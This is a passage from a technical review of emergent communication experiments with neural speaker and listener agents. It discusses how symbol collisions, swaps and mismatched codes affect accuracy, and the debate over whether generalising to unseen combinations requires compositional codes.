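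To make the agents name shapes, Choi and colleagues changed the mixture of pairs so that 25 per cent were the same kind of object, 30 per cent had the same shape in different colours, 20 per cent had the same colour with different shapes, and the rest were random. Agents that named only the colour would now be right 77.5 per cent of the time, barely better than the 74 per cent for always answering "different". Under this mixture the agents developed the partly regular codes described earlier.

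Zhang (2024), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication*, argues that most referential games have this weakness. If the target is a red triangle and no other candidate is a triangle, the single word "triangle" identifies it. The speaker needs two words only if the candidates also include another triangle and another red object. For n images drawn at random from V equally common categories, Zhang calculates the chance that some category appears at least m times:

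P = 1 − (1 − q)^V, where q = Σ (n choose k) (1/V)^k (1 − 1/V)^(n−k), summed over k from m to n

Here q is the chance that one particular category appears at least m times. With 128 images and 10,000 categories, the chance that any two images share a category is about 55 per cent, but the chance that the *target* shares its category with another image is only 1.3 per cent. Naming the target's category would therefore nearly always be enough to identify it.

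This result depends heavily on the number of categories. The photographs Zhang discusses are labelled with 80 kinds of object. If these categories were equally common, at least one other photograph would share the target's category in 80 per cent of rounds. Zhang replies that the photographs contain far more categories than the labels record, and points out that agents limited to one symbol had succeeded in about 60 per cent of rounds.

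Zhang's count also assumes knowledge of the distractors, which the speaker does not have. In the nine-object world with one distractor, at least one of colour and shape is always enough to identify the target, but the speaker can't tell which, so a speaker that always names the colour succeeds only 87.5 per cent of the time. The minimum number of words is therefore lower than the number a speaker needs to send.

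This may explain part of Zhang's results. Zhang generated objects with 20 attributes of four values each and selected rounds in which agents needed at least two words, or at least three, to pick out the target from 64 candidates. When two words were needed, agents limited to two symbols scored about 25 percentage points below the best agents with longer messages. When three were needed, the gap grew to about 50 points. Harder candidates did make the agents use longer messages, as Zhang had predicted.

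### What a collision does to an unseen object

The agents lose reward when they confuse two practised objects, so training tends to give those objects different messages. This penalty doesn't apply to objects they never practise. If the speaker's network responds to the red square much as it does to the red circle, it will send AA for both, and nothing in training would have corrected this.

In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the speaker used the same messages for the red sphere, which was unseen in training, as for the practised grey sphere. In the test of all 40 × 40 pairings, the red sphere had the lowest accuracy of any object shown to the speaker, 90 per cent, and the grey sphere had the second lowest, 91 per cent. The collision therefore seems to have lowered accuracy for the practised object as well.

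A collision between values has a more predictable effect. Suppose that blue and green share the symbol B, and that the experimenter withholds the blue square. The speaker sends BB for it, as the code requires, but during training BB only ever meant the green square, so the listener has learned to answer "green square". The pair can get six of the eight practised objects right, or 75 per cent, but will always fail on the unseen one. The speaker recombines its symbols correctly, and the pair fails only because B does not distinguish blue from green. A score of zero would therefore wrongly suggest that the agents cannot recombine symbols.

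A referential game can hide this failure. If the speaker sends AA for the red square and there is one distractor, that distractor is the red circle in only one round out of eight. In the other rounds, the listener may find the red square by elimination or by resemblance, as Lazaridou and colleagues' listeners probably did when speakers reused old messages for new concepts.

### Swapped values and swapped attributes

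In a *swap*, the listener takes a symbol to mean something other than what the speaker intends. The message may contain all the necessary information, so a listener that knew what the speaker meant by each symbol could still identify the object.

The simplest swap exchanges two values of the same attribute. Suppose the speaker uses B for blue and C for green, while the listener reads B as green and C as blue. The pair gets every shape right but only the three red objects completely right. That is fewer than the six they could get right when blue and green collide, even though the speaker's messages now distinguish all nine objects. In Kottur and colleagues' dialogue game, errors on unseen objects also mostly stayed within the right attribute.

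A listener can also assign a symbol to the wrong attribute. In the positional code, A means red in first place and circle in second, B means blue or square, and C means green or triangle. A listener that reads the places in reverse interprets AB, the message for the red square, as "blue circle". It gets only AA, BB and CC right, because these messages are the same in both directions. For the other six objects, it gets both colour and shape wrong. This error cannot occur in the free-order code, because each symbol has the same meaning in any position.

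But the free-order code can be ambiguous when a scene contains two objects. Suppose the speaker has the symbols A for red, B for blue, D for circle and E for square. To describe a red square and a blue circle, it sends A, E, B and D in some order. To describe a red circle and a blue square, it sends the same four symbols. If the order carries no information, the listener can't tell which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem.

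Two different objects from the nine-object world can form 36 scenes. In half of them, the objects share a colour or a shape, and the symbols fit only one scene. The other 18 scenes collide in nine pairs. The two scenes in each pair have identical symbols and differ only in that the objects' colours are swapped, so even an ideal listener gets at most 27 of the 36 scenes right, or 75 per cent.

Keeping the symbols for each object together solves the problem, as English does by putting "red" next to "square". AE followed by BD then differs from AD followed by BE, even if the order within each pair is free. The positional code can also describe the objects one after the other, with ABBA for the red square and blue circle and AABB for the red circle and blue square. Tests with one object at a time can't show whether agents have learned to group symbols by object, because the colour can only belong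 to one shape.

### Strangers with equally good codes

Two pairs of agents may each develop a perfect positional code and still fail to understand each other. The 72 positional codes for the nine objects all have the same topsim and posdis. But if a speaker and a listener come from different pairs that each settled on one of the 72 codes at random, they will on average get one object in nine right, the same as by guessing. The chance that they share a code is 1 in 72.

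Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication*, tried to train agents that could communicate with partners they had not trained with. Their game has three things to talk about and five symbols, and each message is a single symbol. In each episode, both agents first see the three things one after another while the speaker sends a symbol for each. Then the speaker alone sees one of them again and sends one more symbol. A listener that remembered which symbol went with which thing could understand any speaker that used its symbols consistently.

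Ordinary training did not produce such listeners. Six agents learned to communicate perfectly with copies of themselves, but in 30 pairings with unfamiliar agents their average accuracy was 39 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Each had stored a fixed code in its weights and ignored the introductions.

Cope and Schoots then tried two ways of making fixed codes unreliable. One was *message mutation*, in which the channel sometimes replaces a symbol at random with one the speaker has not yet used in the episode. They also changed the rewards so that the speaker had to give the three things different names and use the name the listener had actually received, and the listener had to give answers consistent with the introductions. With a mutation probability of 0.3, accuracy with strangers reached 98 per cent.

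The new reward was not enough without mutation, because the agents still settled on fixed codes and did worst with strangers. Too much mutation also did harm. When every symbol was replaced, the channel itself guaranteed three different names, so the speaker never learned to produce them, and accuracy with strangers in a normal channel was only 49 per cent.

In *channel permutation*, the channel randomly relabels the symbols at the start of each episode and keeps the same relabelling for every message in it. For example, every A might arrive as D and every D as B. The method needed no special reward. Accuracy with strangers was 96 per cent when all five symbols were relabelled. Relabelling only two helped somewhat, but results varied widely. Training also took longer, about 150 rounds of 50 steps with all five symbols.

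Cope and Schoots made speakers take over from an artificial partner that had introduced a random code. Speakers trained with permutation ignored the new code and used their own. Permutation lets a speaker always use the same code, because the channel changes all its messages consistently. Speakers trained with mutation mostly adopted the new code. Listeners learned to follow unfamiliar codes under both methods.

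Cope and Schoots (2021) note in an earlier version, *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, that full permutation is a form of Other-Play. In Other-Play, agents train with relabelled versions of their partners so that they cannot rely on arbitrary conventions.

These experiments didn't test unseen combinations, since the messages had no parts and the speaker introduced every item. But a positional code should make a stranger's messages easier to understand. Suppose a listener knows that a stranger uses such a code and hears the messages for the red circle, the blue square and the green triangle. It can't tell which place carries colour, because each colour has appeared with only one shape. A fourth message, say for the blue circle, shows which place does, and the listener can then work out the messages for the other five combinations. With a holistic code,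 the listener would need to be introduced to at least eight of the nine. Trained agents might not use this shortcut.

Agents can even misunderstand their own partners. *From Signals to Structure* describes language-model speakers that gave old messages new meanings during a game, so the listener's past experience became misleading.

### Telling the faults apart

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these problems. In the nine-object world, swapping blue with green and reading the places in reverse both leave three objects correct. Scoring each attribute separately shows the difference, because the swap causes errors only in colour.

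| Problem | Whole object right | Colour right | Shape right |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue and green share a symbol | 6 in 9 | 6 in 9 | 9 in 9 |
| listener exchanges blue and green | 3 in 9 | 3 in 9 | 9 in 9 |
| listener reads the places in reverse | 3 in 9 | 3 in 9 | 3 in 9 |
| stranger with a random positional code (average) | 1 in 9 | 3 in 9 | 3 in 9 |

A *confusion table* shows which errors produced these scores. Its rows are the actual colours, its columns are the colours the listener named, and each cell counts how often that combination occurred. If blue and green collide, their rows look the same, because the listener receives the same symbol for both. If the listener swaps them, the rows differ, with blue objects counted under green and green objects under blue. Finding a swap between attributes also requires a table of actual colours against the *shapes* the listener named. For example,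 a listener that reads the symbols in reverse order names every red object as some kind of circle.

Larger worlds also need tables of whole objects, because an average can be high even if the agents use one message for two objects. Choi and colleagues' first pair of agents averaged 95.4 per cent accuracy over all 1,600 pairings of objects, but 88 of these pairings scored below 80 per cent. When the speaker saw a blue box, the listener was right 97.75 per cent of the time, although the blue box shared its message with the cyan cylinder. Objects whose messages overlapped with those of several others did worse, such as the grey box at 93 per cent. The yellow box, which had a message to itself, reached 98 per cent.

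Changing one thing at a time can separate the speaker's faults from the listener's. To find collisions, the experimenter changes an object's colour from blue to green and checks whether the speaker's message changes. To find swaps, the experimenter changes a symbol in the message and checks the listener's answer. When AB becomes BB, a listener that uses the positional code as intended changes its answer from "red square" to "blue square". A listener that swaps blue and green changes it from "red square" to "green square". One that reads the positions in reverse changes the shape instead of the colour, from "blue circle" to "blue square". Chaabouni and colleagues' shuffling test uses the same idea.

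To detect a mismatch between agents trained in different pairs, the experimenter has to train several pairs and test every speaker with every listener. If accuracy is high within pairs but close to guessing between them, the codes may be equally good and differ only in their labels. The experimenter can check this by looking for a relabelling that turns one speaker's messages into the other's. For positional codes with three symbols, there are only 72 to try. If one of them restores the accuracy, the codes differ only in their labels, and if none does, at least one of the codes has a different structure.

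## Does success on unseen combinations require a compositional code?

Researchers have often taken success on unseen combinations as a sign that agents have developed a compositional code. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The agents succeed on unseen combinations.
2. They could do so only by recombining symbols with stable meanings.
3. Their code is therefore compositional.

In a small world, agents can also succeed by elimination, resemblance or luck. A large world rules out most of these alternatives. Suppose there are 100 colours and 100 shapes, the experimenter withholds 1,000 of the 10,000 objects, and the listener has to name both values. A blind guess is right one time in 10,000, and elimination is hopeless if the channel has many spare messages. Chaabouni and colleagues found pairs of agents that got nearly all the withheld objects right in a large world, using codes that hardly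 looked compositional. It is hard to see how the symbols in such codes could lack stable meanings, and researchers still disagree about what the result means.

### Agents succeed when the world is large enough

Chaabouni and colleagues gave their objects two to four attributes with four to 100 values each, creating worlds of 25 to 10,000 objects. They withheld a random 10 per cent of the objects in each world. They usually trained ten pairs of agents per setting, and tested only the pairs that got more than 99.9 per cent of the objects they had trained on right.

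Accuracy on unseen objects rose steeply with the size of the world (rank correlation 0.86). With two attributes of ten values each, accuracy was zero, even though each colour had appeared in training with nine of the ten shapes on average. Smaller networks, which have less room to memorise, also scored zero in this world. With two attributes of 100 values each, the agents described most unseen objects correctly. For worlds of a given size, accuracy did not differ significantly between those with a few attributes of many values and those with many attributes of few values.

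The nine-object world is therefore useful for explaining the red-square test but poorly suited to running it, because a pair of agents that failed there might have succeeded with more colours and shapes. Chaabouni and colleagues raise this concern about earlier studies, including the one by Kottur and colleagues, which used 64 objects. They recommend trying a richer world before concluding that ordinary networks can't generalise. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports a similar result for standard neural networks on other tasks, where more data and larger networks were enough, provided the training examples covered the space of tasks well.

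A larger world also gives agents more objects to practise on. To test whether variety matters separately, Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 objects from each of three worlds of different sizes and trained agents on 90 per cent of each sample.

| Values per attribute | Possible objects | Shapes seen with each colour (average) | Accuracy on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 90 | 92.7% |
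| 140 | 19,600 | 64 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 45 | 22.8% |

The amount of practice was the same in all three cases, so Chaabouni and colleagues attribute the difference to how many shapes each colour appeared with.

However, the channel may explain part of the drop. Messages had three places and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. A positional code for two attributes would give at least one of them only a single place, and 100 symbols can't name the 140 or 200 values in the two sparser worlds. Agents in those worlds therefore couldn't have used a purely positional code.

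### Codes that generalise but score low

If agents could succeed only by recombining stable symbols, pairs with more compositional codes should do better on unseen objects. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this in 141 settings, each with its own world and channel, by correlating accuracy on unseen objects with three measures of compositionality. These were topsim (whether similar objects get similar messages), posdis (whether each position in the message carries one attribute) and bosdis (whether each symbol carries one attribute, regardless of its position). At least one of the correlations was statistically significant in only four settings.

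This is less conclusive than it sounds. Three measures in 141 settings make 423 tests. About four should pass the researchers' threshold by chance, and seven did, which is consistent with no relation. But with ten pairs in a setting, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to pass, so the tests would have missed most moderate relations.

The spread of the scores is better evidence. Chaabouni and colleagues looked at pairs of agents that used three-symbol messages to describe objects with two attributes of 100 values each. Among the pairs that got more than 98 per cent of unseen objects right, posdis ranged from 0.02 to 0.72, bosdis from 0.03 to 0.40 and topsim from 0.11 to 0.64. A pair can evidently get almost every unseen object right with a code that scores close to zero on posdis.

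The researchers examined two codes from this setting, both with more than 99 per cent accuracy on unseen objects. One is the partly entangled code described earlier, which has a posdis of 0.70 and whose last two symbols each mostly encode one attribute. The other is highly entangled, with a posdis of 0.05.

For both codes, they applied the shuffling test described earlier to messages that the listener had decoded correctly. They also reordered the symbols within each message. The table gives the percentage of answers that were still right. Guessing would get each attribute right 1 per cent of the time.

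| | Partly entangled: colour | shape | both | Highly entangled: colour | shape | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep only the first symbol | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| keep only the middle symbol | 1 | 68 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| keep only the last symbol | 89 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| shuffle only the first symbol | 89 | 69 | 61 | 31 | 18 | 6 |
| shuffle only the middle symbol | 100 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 25 | 8 |
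| shuffle only the last symbol | 1 | 100 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 3 |
| reorder the symbols within the message | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Without the first symbol of the partly entangled code, the listener could still name 61 per cent of objects completely. This code is only a weak counterexample to the idea that success requires symbols with stable meanings, because two of its symbols nearly have them.

The highly entangled code is a more serious case. The listener could name the colour at most 8 per cent of the time from any one symbol, and at most 31 per cent from any two. Reordering the symbols ruined communication, so the listener was using their positions, but it was not reading one attribute from each.

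These percentages may understate what the symbols convey. A shuffled message contains symbols that contradict one another, and the speaker may never have sent anything like it. A listener that misinterprets such a message might still use each symbol consistently in normal messages.

### Orderly codes and new listeners

Chaabouni and colleagues also asked whether, conversely, codes that look compositional generalise. They pooled all the agent pairs that had succeeded in training and, for each measure, picked out the codes that scored above 0.5. Of those with high posdis, 90 per cent reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on unseen objects. The figure was 50 per cent for bosdis and 11 per cent for topsim.

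The researchers conclude that a strongly positional code is sufficient for generalisation, though one in ten such codes fell short. It would help to know how many pairs overall passed 80 per cent, because the comparison mixes large worlds, where most pairs did well, with small ones, where none did. This mixture is probably one reason for topsim's poor result, because topsim tends to be higher when the channel is small, and the smallest channels had enough messages only for small worlds.

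Another experiment gave clearer evidence that compositional codes have an advantage. Chaabouni and colleagues ran 30 games in the world with 100 values per attribute and kept the speaker-listener pairs with at least 80 per cent accuracy on unseen objects. They froze each speaker and trained new listeners from scratch on its messages, three of each type. Some had the same design as the original listener, some were a tenth of its size, and some were feed-forward networks, which process the whole message at once instead of symbol by symbol. The table gives the rank correlations with the speaker's posdis for three-symbol messages.

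| New listener | Speed of learning | Accuracy on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| recurrent, 500 units (as in the original) | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| recurrent, 50 units | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| feed-forward, 500 units | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Topsim and bosdis gave almost the same figures. The correlations were weaker with longer messages and mostly vanished at twelve symbols.

The structure of a code was thus a good predictor of how well a new listener would handle unseen objects, but a very poor predictor of how well the original listener did. Differences between networks can't explain this, because the first type of new listener had the same design as the original. A more likely explanation is that the original pair had trained together, so the speaker could settle on any code that its own listener could easily decode. If so, success on unseen combinations depends on the pair as well as on the code.

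Chaabouni and colleagues conclude from this that, in human language, the need to describe new things may not be enough to produce a compositional code. If one arises by chance, they argue, new learners pick it up more easily and it is more likely to survive. Later researchers have built training methods on the same idea.

### An earlier result with 100 pairs

Andreas had already reported codes that generalised without being very compositional. In his game, the speaker described a scene of two objects with two attributes each, such as a red circle and a blue triangle. The listener had to name both objects in full, and the agents got partial credit if only some of the answer was right. Andreas trained 100 speaker-listener pairs, withheld a third of the scenes from training, and scored each code by its tree reconstruction error (TRE), which is lower when fixed pieces can reproduce the code more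 accurately.

Agents with more compositional codes tended to lose less reward on unseen scenes, but they also tended to earn less reward overall. TRE, which is lower for more compositional codes, correlated at 0.50 with the drop in reward between practised and unseen scenes, and at 0.57 with the reward itself.

Andreas attributes the second correlation mainly to trivial codes. If a speaker sends the same message for every scene, the code has a low TRE because that message is easy to rebuild from fixed pieces, but it communicates nothing, so the pair does equally badly on practised and unseen scenes. Trivial codes can't be the whole explanation, because both correlations remained among the pairs that earned more than half the maximum reward on unseen scenes, at 0.6 for the drop in reward and 0.38 for the reward itself.

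Andreas picked out two codes with very different TREs, 4.30 and 2.96, to show that a low TRE is not necessary for generalisation. The pairs of agents using them earned nearly the same reward on unseen scenes, 0.61 and 0.59, but neither pair communicated very well. In the part of the first code that Andreas prints, three of the eight scenes share one message. This evidence is therefore weaker than that of Chaabouni and colleagues, whose entangled codes conveyed almost every unseen object exactly.

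### Codes built by hand

Codes that agents invent differ in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of compositionality. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, avoided this problem by writing the codes themselves and training only a listener. Their objects had two attributes with 31 values each, and they withheld a fifth of the 961 combinations from training.

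One code was positional, and the other was the entangled code introduced earlier, whose two symbols give the difference and the sum of the colour and shape numbers. Both codes use the same 961 messages.

Kharitonov and Baroni then varied the listener's task. In one task, the listener had to name the colour and shape. In another, it had to report their difference and sum, which the entangled code encodes directly. In a third, it had to compute other sums from the two values, which neither code encodes directly. The table shows the results, averaged over 20 runs, for one of the two types of listener they tried, a recurrent network called an LSTM.

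| Task | Accuracy on unseen objects: positional code | entangled code | Passes through the data to learn: positional code | entangled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name colour and shape | 0.97 | 0.08 | 5.3 | 20.1 |
| report difference and sum | 0.06 | 0.97 | 20.1 | 5.5 |
| compute other sums | 0.00 | 0.00 | 30.0 | 26.6 |

They conclude that a compositional code has no advantage in itself, but helps when its symbols match what the listener has to produce. They also suggest that researchers could perhaps stop pursuing compositionality and aim directly for codes that are quick to learn and generalise well.

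In the red-square test (top row), however, the positional code scored 97 per cent and the entangled code 8 per cent. For agents that have to name colours and shapes, the experiment does support the view that success requires a compositional code. The entangled code did as well as the positional code only when the experimenters changed the question to suit it.

A second experiment does contain an entangled code that works on the original task. The speaker described points inside a circle, using one symbol for the horizontal coordinate and one for the vertical, with each coordinate rounded to a grid of 100 steps. In the entangled version, the speaker first rotated the plane by 45 degrees, so each symbol depended equally on both coordinates. The listener had to recover the unrotated coordinates and did about equally well with both codes, on practised and new points.

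Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees amounts to encoding their difference and sum, so this is nearly the same code that failed so badly with colours and shapes. But coordinates are quantities, so a listener can recover the horizontal one by adding the two numbers and rescaling the result, which a neural network learns easily. With 31 separate colours and counting that wraps round, the network would have to discover modular arithmetic from arbitrary symbols. A single symbol gives no information about the colour, so the listener has no partial clues to combine.

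### An entangled code with stable parts

A constructed example suggests one possible reason why Chaabouni and colleagues' highly entangled code worked for separate colours and shapes, while Kharitonov and Baroni's did not.

If the 100 colours and the 100 shapes are each numbered from 00 to 99, the first symbol can encode the tens digits of both the colour and the shape, and the second symbol the units digits of both. For colour 47 and shape 82, the first symbol stands for the pair (4, 8) and the second for (7, 2). There are 100 pairs of digits, so 100 symbols are enough to give all 10,000 objects different messages.

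This code scores very poorly on the usual measures. Each symbol carries as much information about colour as about shape, so posdis and bosdis are 0. Topsim is about 0.17, because changing only the shape usually changes both symbols. Yet each symbol has a fixed meaning in its position. The first symbol in the example always means "a colour in the forties and a shape in the eighties", whatever the second symbol is. A listener can combine this with "a colour ending in 7 and a shape ending in 2" even if it has never seen that object. As in a positional code, the message means the overlap of what its symbols mean.

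The invented code may work somewhat like the constructed one. By Chaabouni and colleagues' figures, each of its three symbols carries 37 to 47 per cent of the information needed to identify the value of each attribute, compared with 50 per cent in the constructed code. The shuffling results fit too. With only one reliable symbol, a listener using the constructed code would name the colour correctly about 10 per cent of the time, and the actual listener managed 4 to 8 per cent. In Kharitonov and Baroni's code, by contrast, a single symbol carries no information about colour.

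Low scores don't rule out stable meanings, because the measures test whether each symbol names one value. Success on unseen combinations may still require recombining symbols with stable meanings, even though it doesn't require symbols that each name one value. These results don't prove that the invented symbols had stable meanings, since each symbol's contribution might still have changed with the other symbols.

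The recombination may also take place mostly inside the networks. The speaker of Chaabouni and colleagues first passes the object through a linear layer, which in effect adds a contribution from the colour to one from the shape, so even an unseen object's internal state at that point is a sum of two familiar parts. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) draws a general distinction between a network that behaves as if it recombined parts and one whose internal representations have that structure, and criticises earlier work for testing only behaviour. In a communication game, the messages are a third place to look for such structure, because the speaker and listener could each represent colour and shape separately and still use messages that mix the two.

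### The case that the codes are compositional after all

In *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, Conklin and Smith reason that if the messages were arbitrary, agents should have no reliable way to describe thousands of objects they had never practised. They argue that the codes are compositional, and that the usual measures score them low only because the codes contain the kinds of variation found in human languages, such as synonyms and flexible word order. One of their examples is the English "went", which expresses an action and a tense in a single form but combines with other words like any other verb.

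Conklin and Smith's agents played a reconstruction game with simple sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood". The subject, verb and object each had 25 options, giving 15,625 possible meanings, and messages had up to six symbols from an alphabet of 26. Conklin and Smith tested the agents on a random set of unseen meanings and on a harder set, chosen so that its combinations differed as much as possible from those in training. They ran each of three network sizes 20 times.

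| Units in hidden layer | Accuracy, random unseen | Accuracy, harder unseen | Average variation | Topsim | Posdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 800 | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

A perfectly regular code for this world would score 0.03 on average variation, and a random one 0.99. The networks' codes fell well between the two. The largest networks had much more variable codes than the smallest but did no worse on unseen meanings.

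Variation did matter early in training, when pairs with more regular codes generalised better. The relationship faded as the codes became regular enough for the task. This could explain why Chaabouni and colleagues found no correlations, since they tested only pairs that had already mastered the practised objects. According to Conklin and Smith, most codes would have been regular enough by then, and extra regularity would have brought no benefit. Average variation didn't fall below 0.43 in any run, so the experiments don't show what happens in very regular codes.

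They also looked at how the messages were organised. They chose the code with the freest word order from those of the smallest networks. Even in this code, the verb mostly affected the start of the message, the subject the middle and the object the end, although individual words sometimes departed from the pattern.

The main problem with the argument is that Conklin and Smith use generalisation as their criterion for compositionality. Every code that passes the test on unseen meanings is therefore compositional by assumption, so Chaabouni and colleagues could not have found a counterexample under this criterion. The measures of variation don't provide an independent test of compositionality, because they can't distinguish harmless synonyms from symbols with no stable meaning.

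The word-order pattern is independent evidence, but Conklin and Smith show it for only one code, and some of the kinds of variation they propose don't fit Chaabouni and colleagues' highly entangled code. If that code merely had free word order, the listener should have coped when the experimenters reordered the symbols, but it didn't. If the code just had synonyms, one symbol should often have been enough to identify the colour. The remaining possibility is that symbols carry several attributes at once, perhaps with several meanings each. The constructed code with tens and units shows that such a code *can* be compositional, but someone would still have to show that Chaabouni and colleagues' code is.

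*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses the same four measures of variation but finds that they still define regularity too narrowly, especially when there are far more possible messages than things to describe. The code just discussed was such a case, with a million possible messages for 10,000 objects.

### A harder test with a rare value

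In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) object to testing generalisation on randomly withheld objects. Every value is still common in training, and neural networks are known to do well on new examples that resemble their training data. Auersperger and Pecina expect compositionality to matter most when a learner has to use a new word after meeting it once or twice. They also doubt that standard networks, without intervention, often develop codes compositional enough to show an effect. If they are right, a lack of correlation between compositionality and generalisation among such codes would be weak evidence that compositionality doesn't help.

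They say of Kharitonov and Baroni's experiment that one can always invent a task to suit a given code. They accept that a compositional code has no advantage independent of the task. But in ordinary life the same features recur and matter for many different purposes, so a word for water is more useful than a word for "water and the wind is blowing".

Their own test used the world with two attributes of 100 values each and three-symbol messages. They made one colour and one shape rare, say crimson and star. In training, crimson appeared only on a star and one other shape, and the star appeared only in crimson and one other colour. The agents trained on these three objects and on 90 per cent of the objects that were neither crimson nor stars. The hard test consisted of the other 196 objects that were crimson or stars.

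Auersperger and Pecina compared the networks of Chaabouni and colleagues with their own design. Their network uses an attention mechanism to select which parts of the input to use for each symbol it produces, and keeps this selection partly separate from what those parts mean. This should make it easier to treat a rare colour like any other.

They first trained speakers and listeners separately on a regular code written by hand. All handled ordinary unseen objects perfectly. On objects with a rare value, the standard speaker was right 83 per cent of the time and the standard listener 44 per cent, while the new designs reached 99 and 100 per cent. Reducing the standard listener's hidden layer from 500 units to 100 raised its score to 81 per cent. A perfectly regular code is therefore not enough if the listener's design prevents it from extending the code to a rarely used symbol.

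They then let speakers and listeners develop their own codes, with 20 runs for each design.

| Design | Practised objects | Ordinary unseen objects | Unseen objects with a rare value | Posdis | Bosdis | Topsim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| with attention | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

The average of 0.42 combines three kinds of outcome. Some pairs failed on almost every object with a rare value, some got nearly half right, and some got nearly all right. The middle group had learned to use either the rare colour or the rare shape, but not both. When a pair failed, it usually replaced the rare value with the same wrong value, whatever the other attribute was.

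No pair with low scores on both posdis and topsim did well on the hard test, and many pairs with high scores failed it. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation, the reverse of what Chaabouni and colleagues had suggested.

There are two problems with calling a compositional code necessary. All the successful pairs used the same attention-based design, which also tends to produce more orderly codes, so the attention mechanism could be responsible for both the success and the order. And Auersperger and Pecina computed the scores on messages for the hard test objects, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues used practised objects. If a speaker can't describe crimson objects, its messages for them are likely to be disorderly, so the failure could be causing the low score rather than the other way round.

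The experiment also tests something different from the red-square question, in which the agents know red and square well but have never seen them together. Auersperger and Pecina anticipate the objection that one or two examples are too few for a neural network to learn a value. They reply that people can learn from so few, and that this ability needs explaining. Their result is compatible with that of Chaabouni and colleagues, because a network with 90 examples of each colour may have enough practice to learn how the colour affects three mixed-up symbols, but a network with two examples of crimson has little chance unless the same single symbol stands for crimson with every shape. However, the pairs with attention did better even on ordinary unseen objects, which Auersperger and Pecina had not expected.

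### What would settle the dispute

Those who think a code need not be compositional would have to find one that generalises but that no reasonable method can break down into reusable parts. Low scores on three measures are not enough. One test would be to write a dictionary from the practised messages, with a rule for combining its entries fixed in advance, and use it to predict what the speaker will say about unseen objects. The dictionary would have to be much smaller than the list of objects, because otherwise it could simply record every message. If the predictions failed while the listener still understood the speaker, the code would be a strong counterexample, though a different dictionary might still succeed.

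Conklin and Smith's position would need such a dictionary to work. It could list several symbols for one value, or symbols that carry two attributes, as long as these entries also held for new objects. That would be evidence of compositionality that doesn't depend on the listener's success. Testing Auersperger and Pecina's claim requires comparing pairs with the same design to see whether scores from practised objects predict which pairs will cope with a rare value.

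In their 2026 survey, Bailey and colleagues leave the question open. They say that compositionality seems to be sufficient for generalisation in some cases but may not always be necessary. When a code generalises despite low compositionality scores, they suggest that the measures may have missed the kind of compositionality the agents developed, or that the task may not have required any. They add that a compositional code may fail to generalise if the agents divide the world into different features from the ones the researchers had in mind.

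They cite an entangled code that did no worse than a compositional one as evidence that success doesn't require a compositional code. They credit this result to Korbak and colleagues, but it closely matches Kharitonov and Baroni's experiment, where the entangled code did no worse only on some tasks and clearly did worse when the listener had to name the original values.

The other results in the survey don't agree either. Yi and colleagues found that topsim correlated strongly with success on unseen objects, two studies with natural images found little connection, and Perkins found that topsim and success could sometimes be inversely related. One reason may be that topsim depends only on the speaker's messages, while success also depends on the listener. The survey recommends relying on both methods, which leaves it unclear how to classify a code that scores as low as 0.11 on topsim but conveys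 nearly every unseen object correctly.

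## Does the listener understand the parts of a message?

The usual measures of compositionality do not take the listener into account. Bailey and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Hugh Perkins with pointing this out about topographic similarity, one of those measures, and with adding that success on new objects may also require the listener to work with the parts of a message.

Suppose a speaker uses a perfect positional code for the nine objects. One listener takes the colour from the first symbol and the shape from the second. Another has memorised each two-symbol message as a single unit. Both identify every practised object, and the code's scores are the same with either listener.

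### Systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this *systematicity*. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, but a speaker of English builds both from the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic too, so thoughts must also have parts. They were criticising the neural networks of the time, which could be trained to handle one sentence without the other.

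In this report, systematicity means that a pair of agents able to communicate about red circles and blue squares can also communicate about red squares. A regular code is not enough for this, because the listener may ignore the regular parts of the speaker's messages, or may respond to the parts of familiar messages but fail on a new combination. Philosophers who study signalling games have found simple learners that fail in each of these ways.

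### Messages that only look composed

These learners use the urns described earlier for Barrett's simulations. The method's usual name is Roth-Erev reinforcement learning, after the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. The speaker sends message m for object o with probability

P(m | o) = R(m | o) / Σ R(m′ | o)

where R(m | o) is the number of balls for m in the speaker's urn for o. The listener draws its answers from its own urns in the same way.

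Barrett, and later Barrett and Skyrms, extended the game to messages with two symbols. Two speakers both see one of four objects (red circle, red square, blue circle or blue square), and each sends A or B. The listener knows which speaker sent each symbol. One can also think of the two speakers as parts of a single agent. Gabriel (2023) reports in *Computational Models Applied to Various Philosophical Topics* that about 73 per cent of Barrett's runs had succeeded after a million rounds, where success means getting more than 80 per cent of all rounds right.

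In a successful run, the first symbol might indicate colour (A for red, B for blue) and the second shape (A for circle, B for square). The message for a red square is then AB, which looks like a two-word description.

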